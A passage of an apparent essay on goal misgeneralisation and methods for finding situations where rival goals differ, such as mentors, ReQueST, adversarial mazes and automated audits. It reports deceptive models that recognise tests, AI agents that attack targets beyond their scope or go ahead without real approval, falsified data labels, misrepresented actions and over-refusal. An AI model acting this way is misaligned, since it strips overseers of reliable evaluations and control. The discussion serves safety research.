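More data may not help if every episode shares some feature that later changes. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Its data fits both the goal "book a restaurant" and the goal "book whatever Alice prefers". During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but no amount of earlier data would include a pandemic. Other features that stayed fixed during training include the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. The calculation above doesn't apply to such features, because the episodes aren't independent.

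Premise 3 is true of only some goals. If Alice cancels a restaurant booking and corrects the assistant, its first mistake provides the missing label. But she has to recognise the mistake. In Shah and colleagues' version she doesn't, because the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to the restaurant. The argument is strongest when no small, noticeable mistake comes before the irreversible one. The deceptive model meets this condition by assumption, because it avoids small mistakes that could lead its developers to correct it.

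### Asking when the situation arrives

A learner that can recognise a distinguishing situation when it arrives doesn't need an example in advance. A KWIK learner abstains whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree, however rare the input. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest keeping every neural network function that performs well in training and deferring to people where the functions disagree. They warn that requiring all the functions to agree may make the system too cautious. Averaging them instead makes the result depend heavily on how plausible the designers initially thought each function was.

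Language models already use a simpler form of asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes written instructions for when a model should get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. In workplace tests designed to provoke mistakes, these instructions reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But purchases are easy to recognise, and OpenAI knew in advance that they mattered. A general method would also have to detect situations where the goals differ that nobody had listed.

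To detect that two goals conflict, a learner needs both among its hypotheses. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, and its rewards became increasingly negative. The agent could observe these rewards, which were enough to reveal that following the partner now conflicted with visiting the spheres in the right order, but nothing in its training had made it compare the two goals. Without examples of this conflict, DivDis and ACE can't be relied on to supply the missing hypothesis.

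Asking for clarification also works only if the system has time to wait for a reply. A delivery robot can wait at its depot, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane until someone answers. Even when there is time, the system must wait for the answer before acting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI published the findings. Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, compared with 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra also tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had recognised that the messages were automated.

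The component that decides when to ask must not serve the wrong goal. Asking is often a learned behaviour, and it can generalise badly. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables, in which the model asked for the missing values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It appeared to have learned to ask at least once, whether or not it needed to. That mistake is harmless, but a deceptive model would have a reason to avoid asking whenever the answer might stop it from pursuing its goal. A separate program could decide when to ask instead, as long as the model couldn't control that program's inputs.

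### What asking a mentor can guarantee

Plaut and colleagues study how well an agent can avoid catastrophe when it can always ask a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who immediately chooses the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up.

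The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both this total regret and the proportion of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to fall towards zero as the number of steps T grows. Standard online learning requires only that the average loss per step fall towards zero, which doesn't rule out a single fatal mistake.

The agent never observes how safe its actions were, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any two situations x and x′,

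|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. In other words, the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a very similar one.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a shrinking proportion of steps can fail almost completely. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many sections and choosing the safe action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million randomly chosen situations but asks only 1,000 questions. It will ask nothing in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so about 450,000 of its actions will be wrong. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor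 would have been certain to avoid it.

The agent can do much better if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each policy a weight and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor for help at random on some steps, and also when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

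If n numbers describe each situation, then apart from constant and logarithmic factors the regret is at most

T^(−1/(2n+1))

and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and n = 1, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, they give 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask most of the time and still have a weak guarantee. Reducing 0.52 to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do better, but they offer little reassurance for situations as complicated as those a general AI system would face.

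The guarantee also depends on the mentor, since an agent that nearly matches a dangerous mentor is dangerous too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. The guarantee also does not fully cover an agent that leads itself into danger, because the regret formula compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. If a self-driving car turns onto a flooded road, the formula compares its driving with how well the mentor would have driven on that road, even if the mentor would never have gone there. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues posed the general case as an open problem: can an agent with only one attempt, whose actions can permanently change its surroundings, learn to perform well while asking the mentor for help less and less often?

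Rare, high-stakes situations may also violate local generalization. The same command to delete files could be safe on a practice server and disastrous on a live one that looks almost identical. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know which description of the situations makes local generalization hold, but it needs a detector that picks up the relevant differences. The algorithm also has no goal apart from matching the mentor, so the results don't apply to an agent whose own goals lead it to avoid asking for help.

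### Agents that recognise tests

When the situations that distinguish between goals are rare, developers can collect more data or create those situations themselves. An agent that recognises tests can defeat both approaches. Suppose developers build N tests in which a deceptive model could act on its own goal, and the model recognises each test with probability r and behaves well only when it recognises the test. If recognition is independent across tests, the chance that at least one test exposes the model is 1 − rᴺ. If r is 50%, ten tests will almost certainly expose the model. If r is 99%, ten tests have about a 10% chance of exposing it, and developers need about 300 tests for a 95% chance. If all the tests share a flaw that the model recognises, adding more tests may reveal nothing.

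Realistic tests can still improve behaviour without revealing that a model is deceptive. A deceptive model that can't tell tests from real use has to behave well in both. This protection lasts only until the model finds convincing evidence that a situation is real.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test evaluation awareness. They often measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI found more of it in Astra than in an earlier model, and so did the evaluation organisation Apollo Research:

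| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | not given | 50.6% |

OpenAI built its simulation from 54,218 tasks that employees had given to coding agents, and estimated that Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had expressed awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't express could still have affected it.

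No run in the simulation contained an action that OpenAI judged to be part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and representative, and the monitor would have caught every such action, we could be 95% confident that these actions occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000. They could still be more than 50 times as common as the one-in-a-million case. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use, which it may not do if it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like tests it has already seen in training.

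Apollo's results illustrate both problems. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have missed the behaviour in Astra about 84% of the time. Apollo also concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned, given its evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

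Evaluation awareness isn't evidence of a hidden goal. OpenAI points out that reasoning about oversight isn't harmful in itself. It can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may act carelessly. AISI couldn't tell how far this explained Astra's attacks in the cybersecurity tests, where the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. But it noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their authorised scope.

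OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that signs of test awareness increased again from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models had similar scores on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz interprets this as a step backward because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future versions of Astra will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. This extrapolates far beyond the published rates, although those rates may understate awareness because they count only what a model writes down.

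Asking a model about its goals doesn't solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Like their lemma about goals, this result doesn't give the probability of failure. Shah and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model must in some sense represent the fact that its designers would object to what it is doing, so researchers might find that knowledge inside the network even when the model's behaviour reveals nothing. They add that training against such a technique might produce a model that also evades the technique.

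Evaluation awareness makes it harder to find out what an agent will do, but it needn't prevent developers from finding out what people want. A programmer who reads about the system that gets its code merged dishonestly can say that those approvals don't count. A reward function that only scores written descriptions of situations has no plans to protect by scoring differently during a test. To find out what people want, someone has to think of the right situation and describe it, but the situation doesn't have to occur.

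## Generating the situations in which rival goals differ

Developers who can't wait for a rare situation to occur may be able to construct it. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are two reward functions that fit all the training data. A program can search for a situation x that maximises

|R₁(x) − R₂(x)| + λ log p(x)

and then ask a person which function scores it correctly. The first term measures how much the functions disagree. In the second, p(x) is the probability that a model of the world gives to x, and the weight λ determines how strongly the search avoids implausible situations.

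For example, one candidate situation might have a probability of one in a thousand and a disagreement of 0.2, and another a probability of one in a trillion and a disagreement of 1. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.13 and 0.72, so the search picks the second. With λ at 0.1, they are −0.49 and −1.76, so it picks the first. With λ at 0, rarity doesn't matter, so a situation that occurs once in a million episodes is as good a candidate as a common one, provided the program can construct it.

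*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the trolley problem. A conductor can let a train continue or divert it onto another track. A consequentialist reward function minimises the number of people harmed, while a deontological one forbids diverting the train into anyone.

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist verdict | Deontological verdict |
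|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 1 | 4 | Continue | Continue |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Continue |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both functions fit its labels. The search would construct a case like the third.

Rewards can also differ harmlessly, as the delivery robot's did after shaping, so it is safer to search for a situation in which the best plan under R₁ scores badly under R₂.

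### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Reddy and colleagues built a system called ReQueST that works as follows:

1. The agent explores without feedback, and a generative model learns from this to produce starting points and predict the results of actions.
2. The system uses the model to generate a hypothetical trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
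4. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, so the average of their predictions serves as a reward function.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied, and the agent then plans its actions using the learned rewards.

In step 2, the system generates one trajectory for each of four criteria. The first is disagreement among the networks, measured by how far each network's probabilities are from the average. If one of two networks gives "unsafe" a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%, the measure is 0.37. If both give it 50%, the measure is zero, because they agree. The second criterion is high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score as good. The third is low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger, and the fourth is novelty.

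The disagreement criterion can miss a wrong goal if all four networks learn it, since they train on the same labels and differ only in their random starting points. Lee and colleagues found that training two image classifiers separately did much less to recover the intended feature than penalising agreement between them. The other three criteria can still help when the networks all agree, because they don't require a rival hypothesis.

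In a simple navigation task, the system started with demonstrations that moved up and to the right, through neutral points, to a goal region. The networks predicted high reward for continuing past the goal in the same direction, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. The first trajectories with high predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

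In the test, agents started in the upper right, near a trap rarely or never reached in training. ReQueST's reward function identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. Methods whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment didn't learn about any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The conditions favoured ReQueST, however. The users were programs that knew the correct rewards, and the researchers wrote the model of movement by hand. They also deliberately placed the trap where ordinary exploration was unlikely to find it. When they tested navigation under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, though it did outperform them in a car-racing game where the training and test conditions were also the same.

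The best value of λ also varied between tasks. Navigation needed λ = 0, because the trap was an implausible location in training. In the car-racing game, only trajectories that were possible under the generative model worked well, since the others were hard to interpret. Developers would therefore have to choose λ without knowing how much the situations in deployment will differ from training.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena so that a network could learn to simulate it. Contractors then spent ten hours watching simulated videos and drawing curves showing how good each moment was. The first set of videos showed random behaviour, and the second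 showed behaviour with very high or very low predicted reward.

Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors caused all of them while exploring. The agent typically ate two of the three apples, while the standard agent ate all three, but only after falling more than 900 times.

In another version, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. It used a reward function learned from the contractors' curves, which gave low scores for approaching the blocks.

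Rare situations can still be rare in simulation if the system samples behaviour at random. Only about 10 of the first 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple. This was too few when contractors used the simpler labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves worked better because they also gave credit for getting closer to an apple.

### An adversary that chooses the mazes

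A search can also look for situations where an agent performs badly, without comparing two reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used minimax-regret training on the mouse, in which an adversary looks for mazes with high regret, which here means the gap between the best possible score and the mouse's own. The adversary can do this without being given "reach the corner" as a rival goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple worlds:

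| World | Intended goal | Rival goal | Mazes that distinguish the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | The cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests |

The share of distinguishing mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, the mouse learned the intended goal only when this share reached about 10% in the first and third worlds, or 1% in the second. In the first world, every adversarial method succeeded at 1%. The strongest adversarial method created new mazes by editing earlier ones and used a program that calculated the best possible score in each. It was robust in all three worlds even at 0.001%.

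Calculating the best possible score is rarely practical in a complicated task, so the researchers also tried using the highest score the mouse had achieved in the same maze. This worked badly with keys and chests. The mouse was unlikely to do well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its best past score was too low to show how much better it could do, and the editing adversary performed worse than random sampling. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a better estimate and a new way to generate levels, which together outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments. But these methods search for difficult levels, which may not be the ones that distinguish between goals.

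The editing adversary could prevent goal misgeneralisation even if none of the original mazes distinguished between the rival goals, provided its edits could create mazes that did, for instance by moving the cheese. Whoever designs the edits must therefore include a change that separates the goals.

More importantly, the reward must be correct in the mazes that distinguish the rival goals. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran there would have no regret in any maze, so the adversary would find nothing to correct. Minimax-regret training can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal when the designers already have the right reward function, but it can't help them find that function. ReQueST addresses that problem by having a person score the unusual cases. Developers could use it to improve the reward function before training the agent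 with an adversary.

### Images that break a correlation

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled images in which the intended and spurious features conflict. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate such images with DiffDiv. This method uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by gradually removing random noise. They trained the model only on images with perfectly correlated features, but it sometimes produced new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training data.

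They then trained 100 classifiers to give the correct labels on the original images and disagree on 3,000 generated ones. Without a disagreement penalty, every classifier relied mainly on the easiest feature. The table gives the share that switched to another feature under the most effective of five penalties:

| Dataset | Easiest feature | Switched, using generated images | Switched, using real images with new combinations |
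|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace, photographs of faces | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

A few classifiers that rely on the intended feature could be enough if a person only needs to choose one. But if the intended feature was the object's shape, at most 2 of the 100 classifiers trained with generated images relied mainly on it. This is a weak standard, since a classifier met it just by identifying shape more accurately than the other features. Most classifiers also still relied on the easiest feature when the researchers used real images, so the quality of the generated images can't be the whole problem.

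How long the diffusion model trains also matters. Early in training, it produces many new combinations but poor images. Later, it reproduces the training data almost perfectly, including the correlations that the researchers want to break, so a more faithful generator can be less useful for finding distinguishing situations. Scimeca and colleagues stopped training at different points for the three datasets. For the coloured shapes, they could use a nearly perfect classifier, trained on the full dataset, to measure how often new combinations appeared, but developers with only the correlated images wouldn't have such a classifier.

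### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write situations in which rival goals differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used them to look for problems in model specifications, the documents that set out how companies want their models to behave. The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 pairs of these values and had three language models write requests that made the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that cloud computing will cut IT costs by half.

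This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. Twelve models from four companies responded to them, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each value and taking the larger one. The threshold for a significant difference was 1.5, which is the result if six models score 6 and the other six score 3. Of 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 did so across most of them.

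The models serve as rival hypotheses about what a good response is. Their disagreement could reflect different companies' aims, so Zhang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own specification. Three models, including one of those five, judged whether each response complied. All five models failed or had unclear compliance in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the five disagreed strongly.

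Some of these failures came from conflicts within the specification. For example, models must assume that users have good intentions, but must also avoid giving dangerous information. A model may be unable to do both when a request has both research and harmful uses.

A search for disagreement between models can miss violations they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues think violated an instruction to present views from across the range of opinion. Models can also disagree strongly when every response complies with the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing. The specification didn't distinguish between these responses.

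The three judging models agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a user wanted to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the judges disagreed about whether a model was allowed to refuse. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find rules that need clearer wording. The specification's writers would still have to decide which interpretation they want.

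### Automated audits

Automated audits use generated scenarios to find out how a model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool that starts from a seed, a researcher's short description of what to investigate. One language model plays the user and simulates any tools that the tested model tries to use, and another then scores the conversation. In tests of 14 models with 111 seeds, Petri elicited several kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse.

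Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and produced 362 conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results of the models then tested. Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned. Meridian Labs developed a later version of the tool, *Inspect Petri*, with AISI's Red Team.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe Bloom, a tool for measuring one behaviour in detail. A researcher names the behaviour, and the tool writes many scenarios that might elicit it. To test the tool, they gave models hidden instructions to adopt one of ten unusual behaviours, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds. Bloom distinguished the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the altered one. On 40 conversations,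 the best judging model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86.

These tools could help determine which of two known goals a model is pursuing. For the model that assigned voyages in Baines and colleagues' experiment, an audit could generate many cases in which following the charter conflicts with choosing the cheapest crew. The model's choices could reveal a preference for low costs even if it endorsed the charter in conversation. But the audit wouldn't show which goal the designers should have wanted.

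### What the search can miss

The generator has to be able to represent the difference between the goals. In a test of ReQueST with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. Reddy and colleagues trained the generator on all ten digits, so it could produce those in the test environment. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, generated environments remove the ambiguity between two goals only if the goals' optimal policies differ in at least one of those environments. For example, mazes that always have the cheese in the corner can't distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, however many are generated.

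Language models make this less of a problem because their training covers so many subjects. A model could easily describe a pandemic to test the assistant that books restaurants for Alice, or a smiling animatronic to test a reward function based on happy faces. But it would still need to choose that description from an enormous number of others. For example, the values Zhang and colleagues used can form about 5.5 million pairs, of which they sampled less than 3%, and about 6 billion groups of three.

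The formula at the start of this section also requires two hypotheses before the search begins. ReQueST needs only one when it shows people the highest-scoring behaviour, as it did in the navigation task. This fails if that behaviour looks fine. For example, a reward function for "reach the corner" gives its top score to a mouse in the corner, but the most plausible such situation also has cheese there, so a person would approve. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining high reward with novelty, which might produce a situation with no cheese in the corner. But novelty isn't always informative. In the digit test, the novel images soon became grainy versions of the same few digits.

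A person's answer about a described or simulated situation may not apply to the real one. The description could omit an important detail, or the simulator could wrongly predict that a harmful plan is harmless. Developers can change one detail at a time to see whether the answer changes. They can also use a reliable simulator where one exists, as *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) did when it adapted ReQueST for comparison.

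A simulation doesn't always have to include the disaster. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment without any of the exploration that contained falls, and the resulting agent was about as safe as before. Low scores near the edge were enough to keep it away. They warn that this may not work without such a warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

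Finally, a model may treat a generated situation as a test, which can make an audit misleading. Anthropic revised Petri's seeds and added a program that flags unrealistic messages before the tested model receives them. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. They also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Some models apparently missed these opportunities, so a model that doesn't misbehave in such a scenario may not have noticed that it could.

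Better writing can remove some signs of a test, such as a simulated user who behaves oddly. Other signs are harder to remove because they are part of what the scenario is meant to test. Anthropic's examples include unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals. A search for situations in which rival goals differ sharply is likely to produce scenarios with these features. Giving more weight to plausibility would make the scenarios look more ordinary, but it might also exclude the rare situations developers most need to examine.

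## Too many hypotheses to list

A search for situations in which two reward functions disagree needs someone to supply the two functions. Often the data fits so many that nobody could list them. Suppose k yes-or-no features always agree in training, as tank type, brightness and camera angle did in the earlier example with k = 3. The features can combine in 2ᵏ ways, and the training labels cover only two of these: all "yes" and all "no". A rule can give either label to each of the other combinations, so the number of rules that fit is

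2^(2ᵏ − 2)

| Features that agree in training | New combinations | Rules that fit the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,022 | about 4 × 10³⁰⁷ |

With tank type and brightness alone, the four rules are "Soviet tank", "sunny", "either" and "both".

If a learner considers every rule that fits the labels it has seen, exactly half of those rules classify any new combination of features as "Soviet" and half as "American". A KWIK learner therefore abstains on every combination it hasn't seen. Each label eliminates half of the rules, but the remaining rules still split evenly on every other unseen combination. With 100 features, the learner would need about 10³⁰ labels, so a cautious learner is useful only if something limits the hypotheses it considers. If it considered only the 100 rules that use a single feature, it would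 abstain at most 99 times.

The number of features isn't fixed either. Armstrong's stacked digits can count as two features or as hundreds, depending on how finely someone divides them. If the unlabelled pictures only swap whole digits, they contain two new combinations, and the learner has four rules to consider. If they also swap the left and right halves of each digit, there are four movable pieces and 16,384 rules. Unlabelled data can therefore make an impossible problem manageable, but only for the differences it contains. If a later picture divides the digits in some other way, the learner again faces rules it had no reason to separate. Armstrong told AXRP that finding the right candidate is a bigger challenge than choosing it from a list.

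### Grue and the blockchain

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of an unwanted hypothesis in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

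Which rule looks simpler depends on the language. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" should be rejected because its definition mentions a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", with the colours reversed. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem strange to them.

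Filan's objection about the bank balance has the same form. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so an AI system is always in a situation outside its past data. For every value that fits the data, another also fits but reverses when the blockchain reaches some greater length. The system can't ignore all new features either, because some of them matter enormously. Filan contrasted a longer blockchain, which shouldn't affect what the system does, with a change that switches off everyone's consciousness, which should.

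Armstrong gave several replies. One was that nothing in people's behaviour supports such a reversal. Another was that strange hypotheses tend to cancel out, because for every hypothesis on which a person starts to want the opposite, there is another on which they start to want the same thing twice as much. Filan asked why the opposite shouldn't instead cancel the ordinary hypothesis, leaving the system with no preference at all. If the ordinary hypothesis gives a value a weight of 1, the opposite gives it −1 and the doubled version gives it 2. Averaging the opposite with the doubled version gives 0.5, which is still positive, but averaging it with the ordinary version gives 0. The strange hypotheses cancel each other only if the system already treats the ordinary one as the centre from which they depart.

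Armstrong then compared the problem to induction about physical facts, which also requires a prior, an initial judgement of how plausible each hypothesis is. He suggested basing the prior on simplicity, on the fact that no other human value seems to reverse like this, and on people's preferences about their own values. Most people would say they don't want their values to reverse when the blockchain grows. Programmers could also add a rule against unexplained reversals.

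This is a good reason to dismiss the blockchain hypothesis, but it isn't a general method for finding the right hypotheses. A rule that values never change when a new feature appears would handle the blockchain correctly but could get consciousness wrong. The two cases differ because of what people care about, which is what the system is trying to learn. Asking people helps with any single case, since they can easily answer a question about a longer blockchain, but the number of features that could trigger a reversal is unlimited.

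### Preferring simple hypotheses

For ordinary classification, a preference for simple rules works very well. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied rules with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, and the researchers used 64 for training, so about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fitted the training data. A learner that picked one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. Neural networks did much better, provided the correct rule was fairly simple.

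With each extra bit needed to describe a rule, the number of rules roughly doubles and the probability that a network with random parameters computes a particular rule roughly halves. Complex rules therefore don't outweigh simple ones through their greater number. Weakening the networks' bias toward simple rules easily upsets this balance. When Mingard and colleagues did so, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but the networks generalised significantly worse on simple targets.

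The simplest goal that fits the data may be the wrong one, just as brightness was the wrong rule for tanks. But a simplicity prior could still produce a good shortlist. Armstrong's example is an AI system that learns from videos of happy people. "Make videos of happy people" fits the data best. He strongly believes, though he hasn't proved it, that "make people happy" comes soon after, well ahead of anything involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, a person could choose "make people happy" from a short list.

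Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a case in which simplicity gives a much worse shortlist. They consider a system that tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. People make mistakes, so the system has to infer both a reward function and a "planner", which is the process that turns the person's wishes into actions. Suppose Alice sets an alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. These explanations all fit:

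| What Alice wants | How she chooses her actions |
|---|---|
| To get up early | Sensibly, except when she is sleepy |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wishes |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | By always picking the worst action |
| Not to get up early | By reversing her wish, then planning as in the first row |

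Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate explanations. All five predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching Alice for longer or in new surroundings can't distinguish between them. But they have very different implications for how an assistant should help her.

A preference for simplicity favours the degenerate explanations. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding perhaps 100 bits of instructions to any explanation that fits her behaviour gives a program that reproduces it, so no such explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. A degenerate explanation needs only the million-bit program and about 100 bits to turn it into a planner or a reward function, so it is close to the minimum. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes. If that adds 10,000 bits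 to the million, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit will favour the degenerate explanation by a factor of about 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is complex, because human irrationality has too many particular details for a short description. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. Which explanation is shortest depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible one is shortest, much as "grue" is simple to someone who grew up with it.

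Their result about the last row of the table is firmer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally complex in any reasonable language. A simplicity prior therefore can't determine whether Alice wants to get up early or wants not to.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't learn from observation alone. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. If the system treats her answer as one more piece of behaviour, all five explanations predict that she will say she wants to get up early. Her answer identifies the right explanation only if the designers have built in the assumption that what she says is usually evidence of what she wants. That assumption is modest, and methods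 that use human labels already rely on it.

### Grouping hypotheses by the actions they recommend

A system doesn't need to distinguish hypotheses that lead it to do the same thing. If a robot has only three possible plans, even a billion reward functions fall into at most three groups, based on which plan scores highest. Reward shaping is harmless for the same reason.

Many systems that ask questions ignore this and pick whichever question reveals most about the reward function. Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely. Under six of them, a delivery robot should take the direct route, and under the other two it should go past the shop. A question about the colour of the parcels would split the eight into two groups of four, but the direct route is best under three functions in each group. Another question would separate the six from the two. The colour question provides 1 bit of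 information and the other only 0.81, so a system that maximises information will ask about colour and be no more certain about the route.

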